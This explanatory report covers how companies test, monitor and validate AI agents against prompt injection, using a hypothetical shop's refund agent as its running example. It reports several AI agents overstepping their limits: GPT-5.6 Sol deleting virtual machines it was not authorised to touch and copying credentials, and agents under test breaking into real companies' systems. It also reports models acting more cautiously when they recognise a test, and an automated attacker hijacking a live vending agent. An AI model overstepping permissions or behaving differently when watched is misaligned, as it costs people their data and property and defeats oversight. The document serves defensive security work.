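OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, is a language model trained to attack other models. It is given a goal and one place where it can change what the target reads, such as a search result. It can test a draft on the target, see what the target does, and revise it before submitting a final version.

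OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it attack other models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. In early experiments with only one defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths made its attacks more varied.

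Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on the scenarios from Gray Swan's second competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The ordinary GPT-5.5 model did about as well as the human participants when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. When GPT-5.5 could try out drafts, it did better than the participants, and GPT-Red did best of all.

This result is compatible with the one from 2025 because the two studies measured human success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a success if any of their participants found a working attack, whereas OpenAI compared average success rates. GPT-Red may beat the average participant and still miss attacks that the best participant would find. GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's earlier models, possibly including GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

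This test began with the attacker's goal and the location of the hostile text already chosen. A thief targeting the shop first has to discover that its agent can issue refunds and that nobody checks which account receives them.

GPT-Red has also attacked a live business. An agent built by Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The agent treated the request as coming from an administrator.

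OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the rate of under 4% shows how well the model resists an attacker it was trained to resist. OpenAI kept some scenarios and types of task out of the training, which makes the test fairer, but an attacker with a different style might do better. *AutoPI* points out more generally that a test can overstate security if it omits a whole technique, even if its attacker adapts the other techniques well.

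When testing a defined scenario, the shop would probably learn more from an automated attacker that can query its agent than from an average human tester. It still needs people to look for scenarios that nobody has defined.

### When a model recognises the test

Some models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. An inbox full of invented names or a payment service that never fails may reveal the test. If the model then behaves more cautiously than it would with real customers, the test underestimates the risk.

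Suppose the shop's agent recognises 60% of the test emails as artificial and never pays a refund on those, but pays on 5% of the others. The measured failure rate is then 2%. If real attack emails contain nothing that makes them look artificial, the agent will fail on 5% of them. Running more tests would make the 2% more precise without bringing it closer to 5%. Tests with an adaptive attacker in the same sandbox could also produce too low a rate, because the agent might recognise those emails as artificial too.

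The shop can make its test data more like real orders and complaints, but it can't be sure it has removed every clue that the data is from a test. This uncertainty affects only the model's behavior, not the rules enforced outside the model.

### What fixed tests are still good for

Fixed tests are better than adaptive attacks at showing whether a change has made an agent worse, because the attacks stay the same while the agent changes. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of a set of known attacks, compared with 99.8% for GPT-5.4, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. This increase is a useful warning, even though the test doesn't measure resistance to new attacks.

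Fixed tests also help a company choose a model. In Gray Swan's second competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. When the organisers replayed the collected attacks, the ranking stayed broadly the same, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the weakest. CAISI concludes that comparing models can help users understand each one's risks, even though participants broke every model.

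A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. At the competition's rates, an attacker needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Opus 4.5. An attacker who has to send the shop 200 emails to steal $90 may give up, and the shop has many more chances to notice the attack.

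However, much of that effort goes into finding the first attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found a working email might therefore need to send it only about twice more to get a second refund, and could share it with others.

The shop should add every attack that beats its agent to its regression tests. It should also keep paying for new adaptive attacks and record how many attempts the attackers had, what they could see and which defences they knew about. "No refunds paid out in 5,000 attempts by an attacker who could read every reply and knew our rules" is much stronger evidence than no failures on 5,000 published attacks.

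## What does continuous validation check that a release test cannot?

A release test shows how one version of the support agent handled the attacks that testers sent it before release. After release, the agent keeps changing, and customers and thieves write to it. Continuous validation means repeatedly testing and monitoring a deployment for as long as it is in use. The shop reruns tests on a fresh copy when something changes and watches what the live agent does.

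| | Release test | Continuous validation |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A copy of the deployment at one moment | The live deployment, and a fresh copy after each change |
| Inputs | Invented emails and orders | Real emails and orders, plus repeated test emails in a sandbox |
| Permissions | Test credentials, which may differ from the real ones | The credentials the agent actually uses |
| Attackers | Testers with known goals and a known number of attempts | Anybody who writes in, with unknown goals and an unknown number of attempts |
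| Frequency | Before each release | On every action, after every change and on a schedule |
| Evidence | A failure rate for the attacks tried | A record of real actions, with an unknown number of missed attacks |
| Cost of an error | The shop releases a bad version or delays a good one | A thief gets paid, or an honest customer doesn't |

Production data is more realistic than test data, but harder to turn into an attack success rate. The shop knows that its release test contained 300 attacks, but not how many of last month's emails were attacks, so two known thefts could have come from two attempts or 2,000.

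In OpenAI's tests, 3.77% of attacks using hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that this rate is not the probability of a breach in production. That probability also depends on how many people attack and what the agent's permissions allow.

Test results can also differ from live data. An August supplement to the model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), says the model scored significantly worse on simulated conversations about self-harm, while experiments with real users showed no increase in bad responses. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so they may contain situations that are rare in real use. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring to find out why the results differed. This example isn't about security, but a shop whose test results differ from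 its production logs would also have to keep monitoring to find out why.

### Changes that make a release result out of date

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, recommends controlled assessment of changes to models, prompts, retrieval sources, tools and the software that coordinates them. For the support agent, any of these changes could make the last test result out of date:

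- a new model version, or a vendor's update under the old name
- new standing instructions
- new tool descriptions
- a change to an MCP server, including its code
- different permissions
- new notes in the agent's memory
- new content or fields in the data it retrieves

The shop makes some of these changes itself and can test them first, but it may not hear about the others. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, warns that model vendors don't always publish a list of changes when they update a hosted model, and that they retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release.

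Even a dated version name may not guarantee the same behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June on the same dated version of GPT-4o. The effect being studied was strong in May and absent from all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. The experiment was not about security, and it is a single case that outsiders can't confirm.

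MCP servers change often. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, and 4.2% had moved their network address to a different host. Many of the silent changes may be harmless, since a rewritten description counts as one. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show whether a server's tools have changed.

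Over a shorter period, changes look rarer. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days. Only 8.6% ever had their descriptions rewritten, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that rechecking only the active servers leaves gaps. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text approved and also checking every server periodically.

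In a "rug pull", an MCP server becomes malicious after users have come to trust it, as happened with the postmark-mcp package. *MCP-38*, from March 2026, reports that MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

An agent's memory changes with every conversation. In one test in *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 found a planted rule in its stored instructions, recognised it as an attack and refused to follow it. But it left the user to decide whether to delete the rule, so the rule was still there for later sessions. A test that ended with the refusal would have recorded a pass. If the operator then switched to a cheaper model, that model would receive the same rule and might follow it.

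Small details attached to a stored note can also affect whether an agent adopts an attacker's content. *MemHarmBench* (2026) compared pairs of cases that differed in a single piece of information attached to the stored content. In one comparison, the change made OpenClaw adopt the attacker's content in 36 cases where it previously had not, and stop adopting it in six. The counts for Claude Code were similar, at 30 and six.

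### A model upgrade that raised one risk and lowered another

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that changing models improved security in one respect and worsened it in another. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0% of a set of known attacks hidden in search results and function calls, compared with 69.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gives no figure for GPT-5.5 on this test. But GPT-5.6 Sol took serious actions that its user had not authorised more often than GPT-5.5 did.

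OpenAI predicted this increase before release by simulating the new model at work. It took the beginnings of its staff's real coding sessions, had both models continue them with simulated tools, and used an automated monitor to grade the results. The monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading credentials to an unapproved service or disabling a monitoring system. When OpenAI's staff began using GPT-5.6 Sol, monitoring of their real sessions showed an increase of similar size.

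In one real session, a user allowed the agent to delete three specific virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others and deleted work on them without asking. In another session, it found stored credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running. No attacker was involved in either case. A company that ran only hijacking tests would have recorded the upgrade as an improvement.

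OpenAI says these actions remained rare in absolute terms, and that instructions emphasising persistence can make them more common. An instruction such as "keep going until the complaint is resolved" might therefore be harmless with one model but risky with the next, which is a reason to test the model and the instructions together.

The card also suggests that a model can change while keeping its name. It gives GPT-5.5 a score of 100% against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, up from the 96.3% that OpenAI reported in April 2026. According to the card, figures for older models come from recent versions of them. GPT-5.4's score is 99.8% in both reports, so the difference probably reflects a change in GPT-5.5 more than a change in the test. A company relying on the April result would have had an outdated figure.

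### Using a fingerprint to choose the tests

The shop can detect many changes by calculating a hash of each text and file in the deployment it tested. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if even one character of the input does. The shop stores the hashes with the test results and regularly compares them with new hashes calculated from the live system.

| Component | What the shop records | What a change triggers |
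|---|---|---|
| Model | Full version name and settings | All hijacking tests and ordinary complaints |
| Instructions | Hash of the text | All hijacking tests and ordinary complaints |
| Tools | Hash of the code and descriptions | A static scan, ordinary software tests and attacks that use the tool |
| MCP server | Address, hash of the definitions it sends, and its answers to fixed test calls | A block on the new definitions until somebody approves them, then attacks through the server's output |
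| Permissions | The rights listed by the payment service and the database | An exact test of every limit |
| Guardrails | Hash of the rules | An exact test of every rule, and ordinary complaints |
| Memory | A weekly copy | Hijacking tests that start from the copy |
| Retrieved data | Hash of the policy pages, and the list of database fields | Refund cases for a changed policy, attacks through any new field |

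If the database supplier adds a field that customers can fill in, the list of fields no longer matches the fingerprint. The mismatch triggers tests that put hostile text in the new field. Without this check, the shop might never notice the field.

The fingerprint should include the settings because they can affect the result. In the browser tests that VentureBeat reported, 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded with safeguards and reasoning on, and none succeeded once Anthropic turned reasoning off.

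A version name in the fingerprint must be exact. In August 2026, OpenAI had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once, one in ChatGPT and an older one in its coding product. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" alone would not identify which one the shop had tested.

The agent's memory and the customer records change all day, so rerunning the tests after every change is impractical. Testing a copy once a week is a compromise, but a planted note could go undiscovered for up to a week.

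Choosing tests by component can also miss a problem that several changes cause together, even if each change passed alone. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) therefore replays its whole collection of test cases against the current set of rules, and the shop could likewise run its full suite once a week. A replay still finds only failures that at least one test case triggers.

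Some changes don't alter any recorded version or file. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical calls to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. Seven tools gave different answers even though every server's version number stayed the same. One of the seven reported current conditions, so its answers were supposed to change. In a separate test with a simulated rug pull, checking each tool's identity through its behaviour cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

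The shop could check for changes in the model by sending the same 50 attack emails to a sandboxed copy of the agent every day. Suppose the agent normally fails on 1% of them, and the shop raises an alarm if it fails on three or more in a day. If the runs are independent, a false alarm occurs about once every 72 days. If an unannounced update raises the failure rate to 10%, the shop has an 89% chance of detecting it on the first day. A rise to 2% has only about an 8% chance of triggering an alarm each day.

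The shop must then decide what the agent may do until the tests are complete. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent as soon as its model changes, with no exceptions for agents in its two highest risk tiers. The shop need only remove the refund tool and can let the agent keep answering questions. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) treats a model change forced by a vendor as a new release, even if the company has changed no code.

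The model that monitors the agent must also be checked for changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions used to grade essays and found that, in all five, the two versions differed in how severely they graded. If the shop updates the model that checks its agent's replies, a sudden drop in reported violations may only mean that the new version is more lenient.

### Monitoring each action

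A runtime monitor, which watches a live agent's actions, depends on good records. TechRepublic recommends logging tool calls, authorisation decisions, the resources the agent accessed and unusual sequences of privileged actions. For each refund, the shop would need to record the email that started the run, the order number, the amount, the account, the records the agent read beforehand, the payment service's decision and the deployment's fingerprint.

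A program can check some rules exactly on every action:

- The refund is at most $100 and goes to the original card.
- The customer record belongs to the person whose complaint the agent is handling.
- The agent has not already paid a refund for this order.
- Total refunds today are below $2,000.

The shop can enforce these rules before each action and also check its logs against them to find refunds that bypassed enforcement.

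Other questions depend on meaning, such as whether a complaint justifies a refund or whether a reply makes a false promise. These need a classifier, a model that sorts actions or texts into acceptable and suspicious ones. A classifier misses some violations and flags some harmless cases, and so does a rule that only approximates what the company wants to know. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which formal rules caught most attacks in recorded runs but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

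A rule can also become less useful when the agent improves. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simple monitor meant to prevent wrong answers. One rule, which stopped the agent after repeated tool errors, was right 85% of the time. After the researchers gave the agent better descriptions of its tools, most of those errors disappeared, and the monitor as a whole did worse than stopping the agent at random. The shop should therefore compare its monitor with random checks of the same number of actions, and repeat the comparison after major changes.

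Infosecurity Magazine distinguishes events that need investigation from those that need immediate intervention. The choice between an alert and a block should depend on how likely the monitor is to be right, whether the shop can undo the action, and how much harm a delay would do. A refund to a stranger's account breaks an exact rule, so the monitor should block it. If a classifier flags a complaint as doubtful, it makes sense to hold the refund for an hour, since the customer will hardly notice. A doubtful sentence in a reply about opening hours needs only an alert. The shop can't undo sending out a customer's record, so an alert afterwards would come too late.

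A company can test a new rule on live traffic before letting it block anything. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a "shadow mode", which runs new rules on a sample of that traffic without affecting users. A person reviews each new version before it goes live, and the company can switch back to the previous one if results get worse. The shop could run a proposed rule in shadow mode for a week to see how many honest customers it would have refused.

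### Ten attacks among a million calls

False alarms are a bigger problem for a live monitor than for an LLM judge in a test, because attacks are usually much rarer among live calls. Suppose a company's support agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about ten true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 is real. At one minute per alert, checking them all would take about 167 hours of work every day.

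Catching the last 1% of attacks would hardly help. The company has to reduce the false alarms.

| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Catches every attack, same false-alarm rate | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Checks only the 20,000 calls that send money or data out | 9.9 | 200 | 5% |
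| Adds a second check that keeps 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 8.9 | 500 | 2% |
| Checks only those 20,000 calls and adds the second check | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |

The fourth and last rows assume that all ten attacks are among the 20,000 calls. The second check helps this much only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Two copies of one model with slightly different instructions would probably make many of the same mistakes.

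Combining related alerts saves work. One doubtful refund may mean little, but five refunds to the same new account are worth investigating. The company can also plant a fake customer record. No legitimate task requires it, so any attempt to send it out is a strong sign of an attack.

Published detection rates can be misleading without the share of cases that were harmful. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model that caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. In a test set where 8.1% of runs were rogue, a share the paper describes as realistic, 60% of the model's alerts would be correct. But if only ten runs in a million were rogue, about one alert in 5,900 would be correct.

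Anthropic uses a second check in Claude Code's "auto mode", where a classifier decides whether the agent may act without asking the user. gu-log (2026) relays the company's measurements.

| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's intent | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
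| 1,000 invented data thefts | Thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also let more harmful actions through. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 real examples. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would block about 4,000 of every million harmless calls. Anthropic can accept this because wrongly blocking a call usually does little harm. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm that denies an honest customer a refund would be more expensive for a shop.

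Error rates also vary greatly with the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside study of 253 actions. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The study deliberately varied how clearly the user had specified the task and how much damage a mistake could do. Neither set of error rates necessarily applies to a refund agent.

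Very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. If a classifier raises no alarm on 10,000 harmless calls, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is still 0.03%, or 300 false alarms in a million calls.

Continuous monitoring can produce few alerts. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months and received about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, but nobody knows how many violations both the monitor and the employees missed.

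People who review alerts or approve actions make many mistakes. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject a coding agent's commands. According to Hyrax, only 13.6% of them stopped a dangerous command, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approving commands in a paid study differs from approving refunds at work, but the result suggests that the 90% detection rate assumed in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation is optimistic. Reviewers would probably also catch fewer problems over time in a queue where 999 of 1,000 alerts are false.

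### NIST's report on monitoring

NIST examined the state of monitoring in its report AI 800-4, published in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operations:** is the service consistently available across its infrastructure?
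- **Human factors:** is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- **Security:** is it secure against attack and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow laws, standards and other rules?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it benefit people more widely?

The only security-specific obstacle the report lists is that an AI system may behave differently when it detects monitoring. It groups other security problems, such as the lack of clear ways to report incidents and vulnerabilities, with the difficulties that affect every category. The report therefore gives the shop no method for detecting a hijacked refund.

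Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as an operational problem, but it can also prevent a security investigation. The shop's email server has the complaint, the agent's software has the tool calls, the payment service has the refund, and the model vendor may have further records. Unless all these systems store a common identifier for the run, an investigator has to match their records by time, which becomes unreliable when several complaints arrive in the same minute. More logging also increases the privacy risk, because the records contain customers' names, addresses and complaints.

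How often to monitor and what should trigger a new evaluation remain open questions, and one workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For the support agent, the timing could depend on the type of check. Exact rules can run on every action, targeted tests after every change in the fingerprint, and the full suite once a week, although no measurement shows that weekly runs are better than daily or monthly ones.

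The report calls best practices and validated methods "nascent", and participants said it was often unclear what to measure. Companies also lack correct answers to compare their results with, since nobody labels each real email as an attack or an ordinary complaint. The literature review stopped in June 2025, and companies have published more measurements since. But Anthropic and OpenAI mostly tested their own monitors on their own data, so the report's call for trusted guidelines still applies.

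### From an incident to a lasting test

A production incident is most useful if it leads to a test that fails until somebody fixes the cause. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its coding agents' mistakes, which include deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction and uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. It drew on such cases when designing auto mode. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends turning incidents into regression tests, and *AGENTSAFE* (2025) proposes also adding new attacks found by red teams to the tests.

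After the refund theft, the shop could proceed as follows.

1. It switches off the refund tool and saves the trajectory, the fingerprint and a copy of the memory before anything changes.
2. It recreates the deployment in a sandbox, replaces the customer's personal data and sends the same email.
3. It repeats the run, because the email may not work every time. Suppose it produces a refund in three of 20 runs.
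4. It looks for the cause. The model obeyed a stranger, and the payment service allowed a refund to an account that had nothing to do with the order.
5. It writes two tests. An ordinary software test requests a refund to the wrong account and expects a refusal. A hijacking test sends the email and several variants to the whole agent.
6. It confirms that both tests fail on the old version, then fixes the agent and runs them again.
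7. It searches its logs for earlier refunds to unrelated accounts, and adds the tests to its regular suite.

The repetitions in step 3 affect how the shop should interpret step 6. An email that works in 15% of runs has about a 20% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten clean runs would be poor evidence that a change to the instructions had fixed the problem. One refusal is enough evidence that the payment rule works, as long as the code stays the same.

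The shop may be unable to reproduce the incident if the vendor has since replaced the model or the decisive note is no longer in memory. It can still test the payment rule, because that test doesn't involve the model. If it can't establish why the model obeyed, it should record the incident as unexplained.

Looking only at known incidents would miss thefts that nobody reported. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends classifying every production run, including those that appear successful, and sending each finding to the part of the system that must change. The fix might be a new test, a corrected policy or a narrower permission. The paper also forbids any program that improves the agent from changing the criteria it is judged by. If the shop asks a coding agent to fix the refund problem, that agent shouldn't be able to edit the test.

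### Does continuous validation reduce incidents?

No published study appears to have compared incidents in similar deployments with and without continuous validation. The available evidence covers parts of the process.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) comes closest to answering this question, using a simulation of robots and other embodied agents that receive upgrades. Screening blocked 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 good ones. A separate six-round experiment tested the full process, which also included trial operation, monitoring and a return to the old version when necessary. There were no unsafe activations with the full process, but without checks the rate reached 100% by the fourth round. The researchers chose which faults to introduce, so the results show that the process works on those faults but don't show that it would prevent attacks on a company's agent.

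Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in production sessions and reports that auto mode did at least as well on every measure. However, the company was assessing its own product, the comparison was between two kinds of oversight, and users who chose auto mode may have worked on different tasks.

A better study would need many deployments, because serious incidents are rare. If 2% of deployments had an incident each year and continuous validation halved that, researchers would need about 2,300 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would also have to look for incidents equally hard in both groups, because companies using continuous validation might otherwise report more incidents just because they notice more of them.

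## How can an agent in production be attacked on purpose without doing harm?

Suppose the shop now allows refunds only to the original card, and the rule works in its sandbox tests. Those tests use only the test payment service, so they won't reveal whether somebody set up the live service separately and forgot the rule. The test copy may also lack the notes from thousands of real conversations, or a connection to the parcel company that a colleague added last week. Only the live agent has all the real permissions, data and connected systems, so a team may have good reason to attack it on purpose.

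A live agent is hard to attack safely because its actions have real effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) took 281 tools from a production catalogue but simulated their responses. Live tools limit the number of calls, may change real customers' data and often have no isolated test environment. It therefore makes sense to start with the methods that interfere least with the live system.

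### Replaying recorded runs

A replay uses records of past runs, so no call reaches a live system. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one in which a new model receives exactly the tool results the old model received, and a report compares their conclusions step by step. The shop could replay last month's complaints with a new model and look for refunds that the old one didn't attempt.

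The method fails when the new model makes a call that the old one never made, because the record holds no result for it. A newly successful hijacking would typically involve such a call. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the simulator can return the recorded result for an identical call and infer a plausible one for a similar call. It can also consult past calls from other conversations and read-only versions of network services. With this material, simulated runs passed for real ones in 49.5% of comparisons, where a perfect simulation would score 50%. Without it, they passed in 11.6%.

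OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports a larger study of about 1.3 million chat conversations. The study's predictions of how often a new model would misbehave after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about ten. Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all the cases in traditional benchmarks.

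Replay can't reliably measure rare failures, which for OpenAI meant failures that occurred in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The shop's records are also mostly honest complaints, so the shop would have to insert attacks itself.

Replay can also be used to check a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision, then replays some of them and runs the others with new code. After the refund theft, the shop could feed the model's recorded refund request to the repaired refund tool and check that the tool refuses it. On six small incidents built for the purpose, including a swapped payout account, such replay tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

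Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51 of them, and none of the others let the recorded unsafe action through. However, 110 of the changes had no effect that any test based on those recordings could detect. For example, a test based on a $500 refund wouldn't reveal that somebody had raised the limit from $100 to $400, because both limits block the refund. The replay can also do harm if it runs the real refund tool, which would pay the refund again, so that tool should point to a sandbox.

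### Running a shadow copy

A shadow copy receives the same live input as the current agent, but its actions have no effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers learned controllers rather than language-model agents, places shadow testing after simulation and replay and before a limited release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk medical uses because staff can assess the outputs before anyone acts on them.

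In the shop, every email would go to both the live agent and the shadow. The shadow could read the customer database, but a gateway would intercept its refunds and replies, record them and return a fake confirmation. If the shadow attempted a refund that the live agent didn't, a person would read the email. That review could reveal a real attack of a kind nobody had tested for. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures will appear only in real use, however much a developer tests beforehand.

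The comparison becomes less informative as a conversation continues. The customer sees only the live agent's replies, so the shadow soon has to continue a conversation based on replies it didn't write. The invented confirmation also hides whether the payment service would have refused the refund.

A shadow can still cause harm through calls that seem only to read. For example, fetching a web page can leak data if the address contains a customer's details. If the shadow shares the live agent's memory, a malicious note saved by one can mislead the other. The shadow therefore needs its own memory and a short list of permitted calls, with all other calls blocked.

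### Creating synthetic customers

To include the real payment service in a test, the shop can add invented customers to its live database and give each one a cheap order paid for with the shop's own card. A tester then emails the agent as one of these customers, so the message passes through the real filters and the agent uses its real credentials. If one invented customer asks for another's address, the tester can detect excessive access without seeing a real person's record.

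The Hacker News reports that the security company Varonis built a test agent on OpenClaw and gave it a mailbox of synthetic business data. One plain email persuaded the agent to forward access keys and a customer export to an outside address, but the leak was harmless because all the data was fake.

Synthetic customers can give a false result if the live system treats them differently from real ones. For instance, if the fraud filter ignores test accounts, the test doesn't show how the filter handles real accounts. Test orders can also affect the rest of the business, since the warehouse may ship them and the accountant may count them as sales. An invented email address may belong to somebody, so the shop should use only addresses on a domain it owns.

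### Planting marker data

The fake customer record that a monitor can watch for is one kind of marker data, also called canaries or honeytokens. Another is an access key that grants no access but raises an alarm if anybody tries it. If the shop plants different markers in the database and the agent's memory, the marker that appears in an outgoing message shows where the leak began.

Markers are much better at revealing bulk theft than the theft of one person's data. Suppose 50 of the shop's 100,000 customer records are fake and a thief takes records at random.

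| Records stolen | Chance that at least one is a marker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 92% |

A thief who wants a particular customer's address will never touch a marker. Searching for a marker's exact text also fails if the agent translates or encodes the text before sending it out. Markers can also cause false alarms, for instance when a colleague sends a newsletter to every address in the database.

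### A scheduled attack on the support agent

The most intrusive method is to send the live agent a real attack, with limits on the damage and a way to stop it. OpenAI (2026) listed points it would review in outside tests of its models, including scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. The shop could settle the same points for a monthly test. The details here are invented.

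| Item | The shop's plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the live agent attempt a refund to the wrong account, and does the live payment service refuse it? |
| Customer | One synthetic customer with a $12 order, paid with the shop's own card |
| Refund destination | A second account that the shop owns |
| Attack | One prepared email, sent on a Tuesday at 10:00 |
| Limits | At most $12 for this customer, replies only to the shop's own addresses, and 30 minutes in total |
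| Stop conditions | While handling the test email, the agent opens a real customer's record, contacts another address or uses a tool that isn't in the plan, or the live log stops |
| Stop switch | Withdraws all the agent's credentials and sends incoming email to staff |

The $12 limit equals the refund requested, so it can't cause the refusal that the test checks for. With a lower limit, the payment service would reject the refund even if the rule about the original card were missing.

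1. The support manager confirms that the shop still owns both accounts and the sender's domain. She tries the stop switch, restores the agent and saves a list of its memory notes.
2. The email arrives. The label that identifies it as a test is in the mail server's log, which the model can't read.
3. The manager watches each tool call. The payments team doesn't know about the test, because the shop also wants to learn whether anybody notices the alert.
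4. The agent requests a $12 refund to the second account, and the payment service refuses.
5. The agent sends a polite reply and saves a note that this customer wants refunds paid to the second account.
6. The payments team sees the alert four minutes later and calls the manager.

The live rule and the alert both worked, but the email still hijacked the agent. The note is a second failure because it could influence how the agent handles this customer's next complaint.

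If the agent had ignored the email, the shop would have learned almost nothing about how often the agent fails. After one clean run, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95%, and a year of clean monthly tests would lower it only to 22%, so the rate is better measured in the sandbox. The payment rule would also have gone untested, so the shop would have to send the same refund request directly to the live payment service, using the agent's credentials.

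To clean up, the shop first saves a protected copy of the trajectory, then deletes the note and any summary the agent made from it. It shouldn't restore the entire memory from before the test, because that would erase notes about real customers who wrote in the meantime. It cancels the order and removes the synthetic customer from mailing lists, sales figures and any data used to train a fraud classifier. It marks the entries in the payment ledger as a test but leaves them in place so the accounts still add up.

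Finally, the shop searches the memory for the second account's number. It also sends an ordinary complaint from the same synthetic customer to check that the agent no longer suggests the second account. It then deletes that customer's record and the notes from this last check.

A scheduled test should not start automatically if the person responsible for the stop switch is away. The scheduler can require that person to confirm that they are present a few minutes before the test.

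### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, several organisations found that agents under test had acted against real people or companies. Most of these were tests of hacking ability, in which agents were told to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, often with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Four AI developers had such cases in tests run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had another in its own tests.

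| Developer or tester | Date | Internet access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Irregular | From April, disclosed 30 July | Open by mistake | Six runs broke into systems at three organisations |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Disclosed 4 August | Open by mistake | A model exploited a real website |
| Meta, with Irregular | Confirmed 5 August | Open by mistake | A model broke into one company |
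| Google, with Irregular | May, confirmed 18 September | Open by mistake | A model broke into three companies |
| AISI | 25–28 July | Allowed on purpose | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |

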